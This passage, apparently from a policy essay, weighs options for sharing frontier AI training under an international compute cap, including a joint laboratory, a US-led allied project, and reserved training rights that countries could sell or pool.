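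The memo's case for such a laboratory is optimistic in places. It notes that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but some of those 87 already work for American companies, and the laboratory would have to persuade them to leave. The memo also assumed that Europe would have five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, which is unlikely because the EU's tender has been delayed. Smaller joint efforts exist, and a post on the OECD's AI policy site cites the Trillion Parameter Consortium, which brings together supercomputing centres and research laboratories from around the world.

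The United States could lead a joint laboratory instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the United States and its allies do frontier training runs together. With American chips and staff, that project could start much sooner, but its smaller members would still depend on the United States. It would also leave out China, and probably most of the 150 or more countries that ITU says lack suitable data centres.

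Leading countries would give up the least by reserving training rights for other countries if the cap were low. A country could use one run of 10^24 FLOP to train a model on its own languages and laws for about $1 million. Under MIRI's draft, these rights would need to bind the American and Chinese inspectors, for example by requiring them to approve a run within 30 days unless they found a specific breach. Otherwise either government could block the run by withholding its approval. These rights would work best alongside guaranteed access to the stronger models trained before the cap.

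Under Aguirre's cap, a country that couldn't afford a training run could sell its right to a richer country. The sale would bring in money but return the training to the incumbents. The country would do better to contribute its right to a joint laboratory in exchange for a vote and permanent use of the models. Twenty countries that pooled one right each could carry out 20 training runs, or more realistically two or three, and leave the other rights unused, which would also reduce the total risk.
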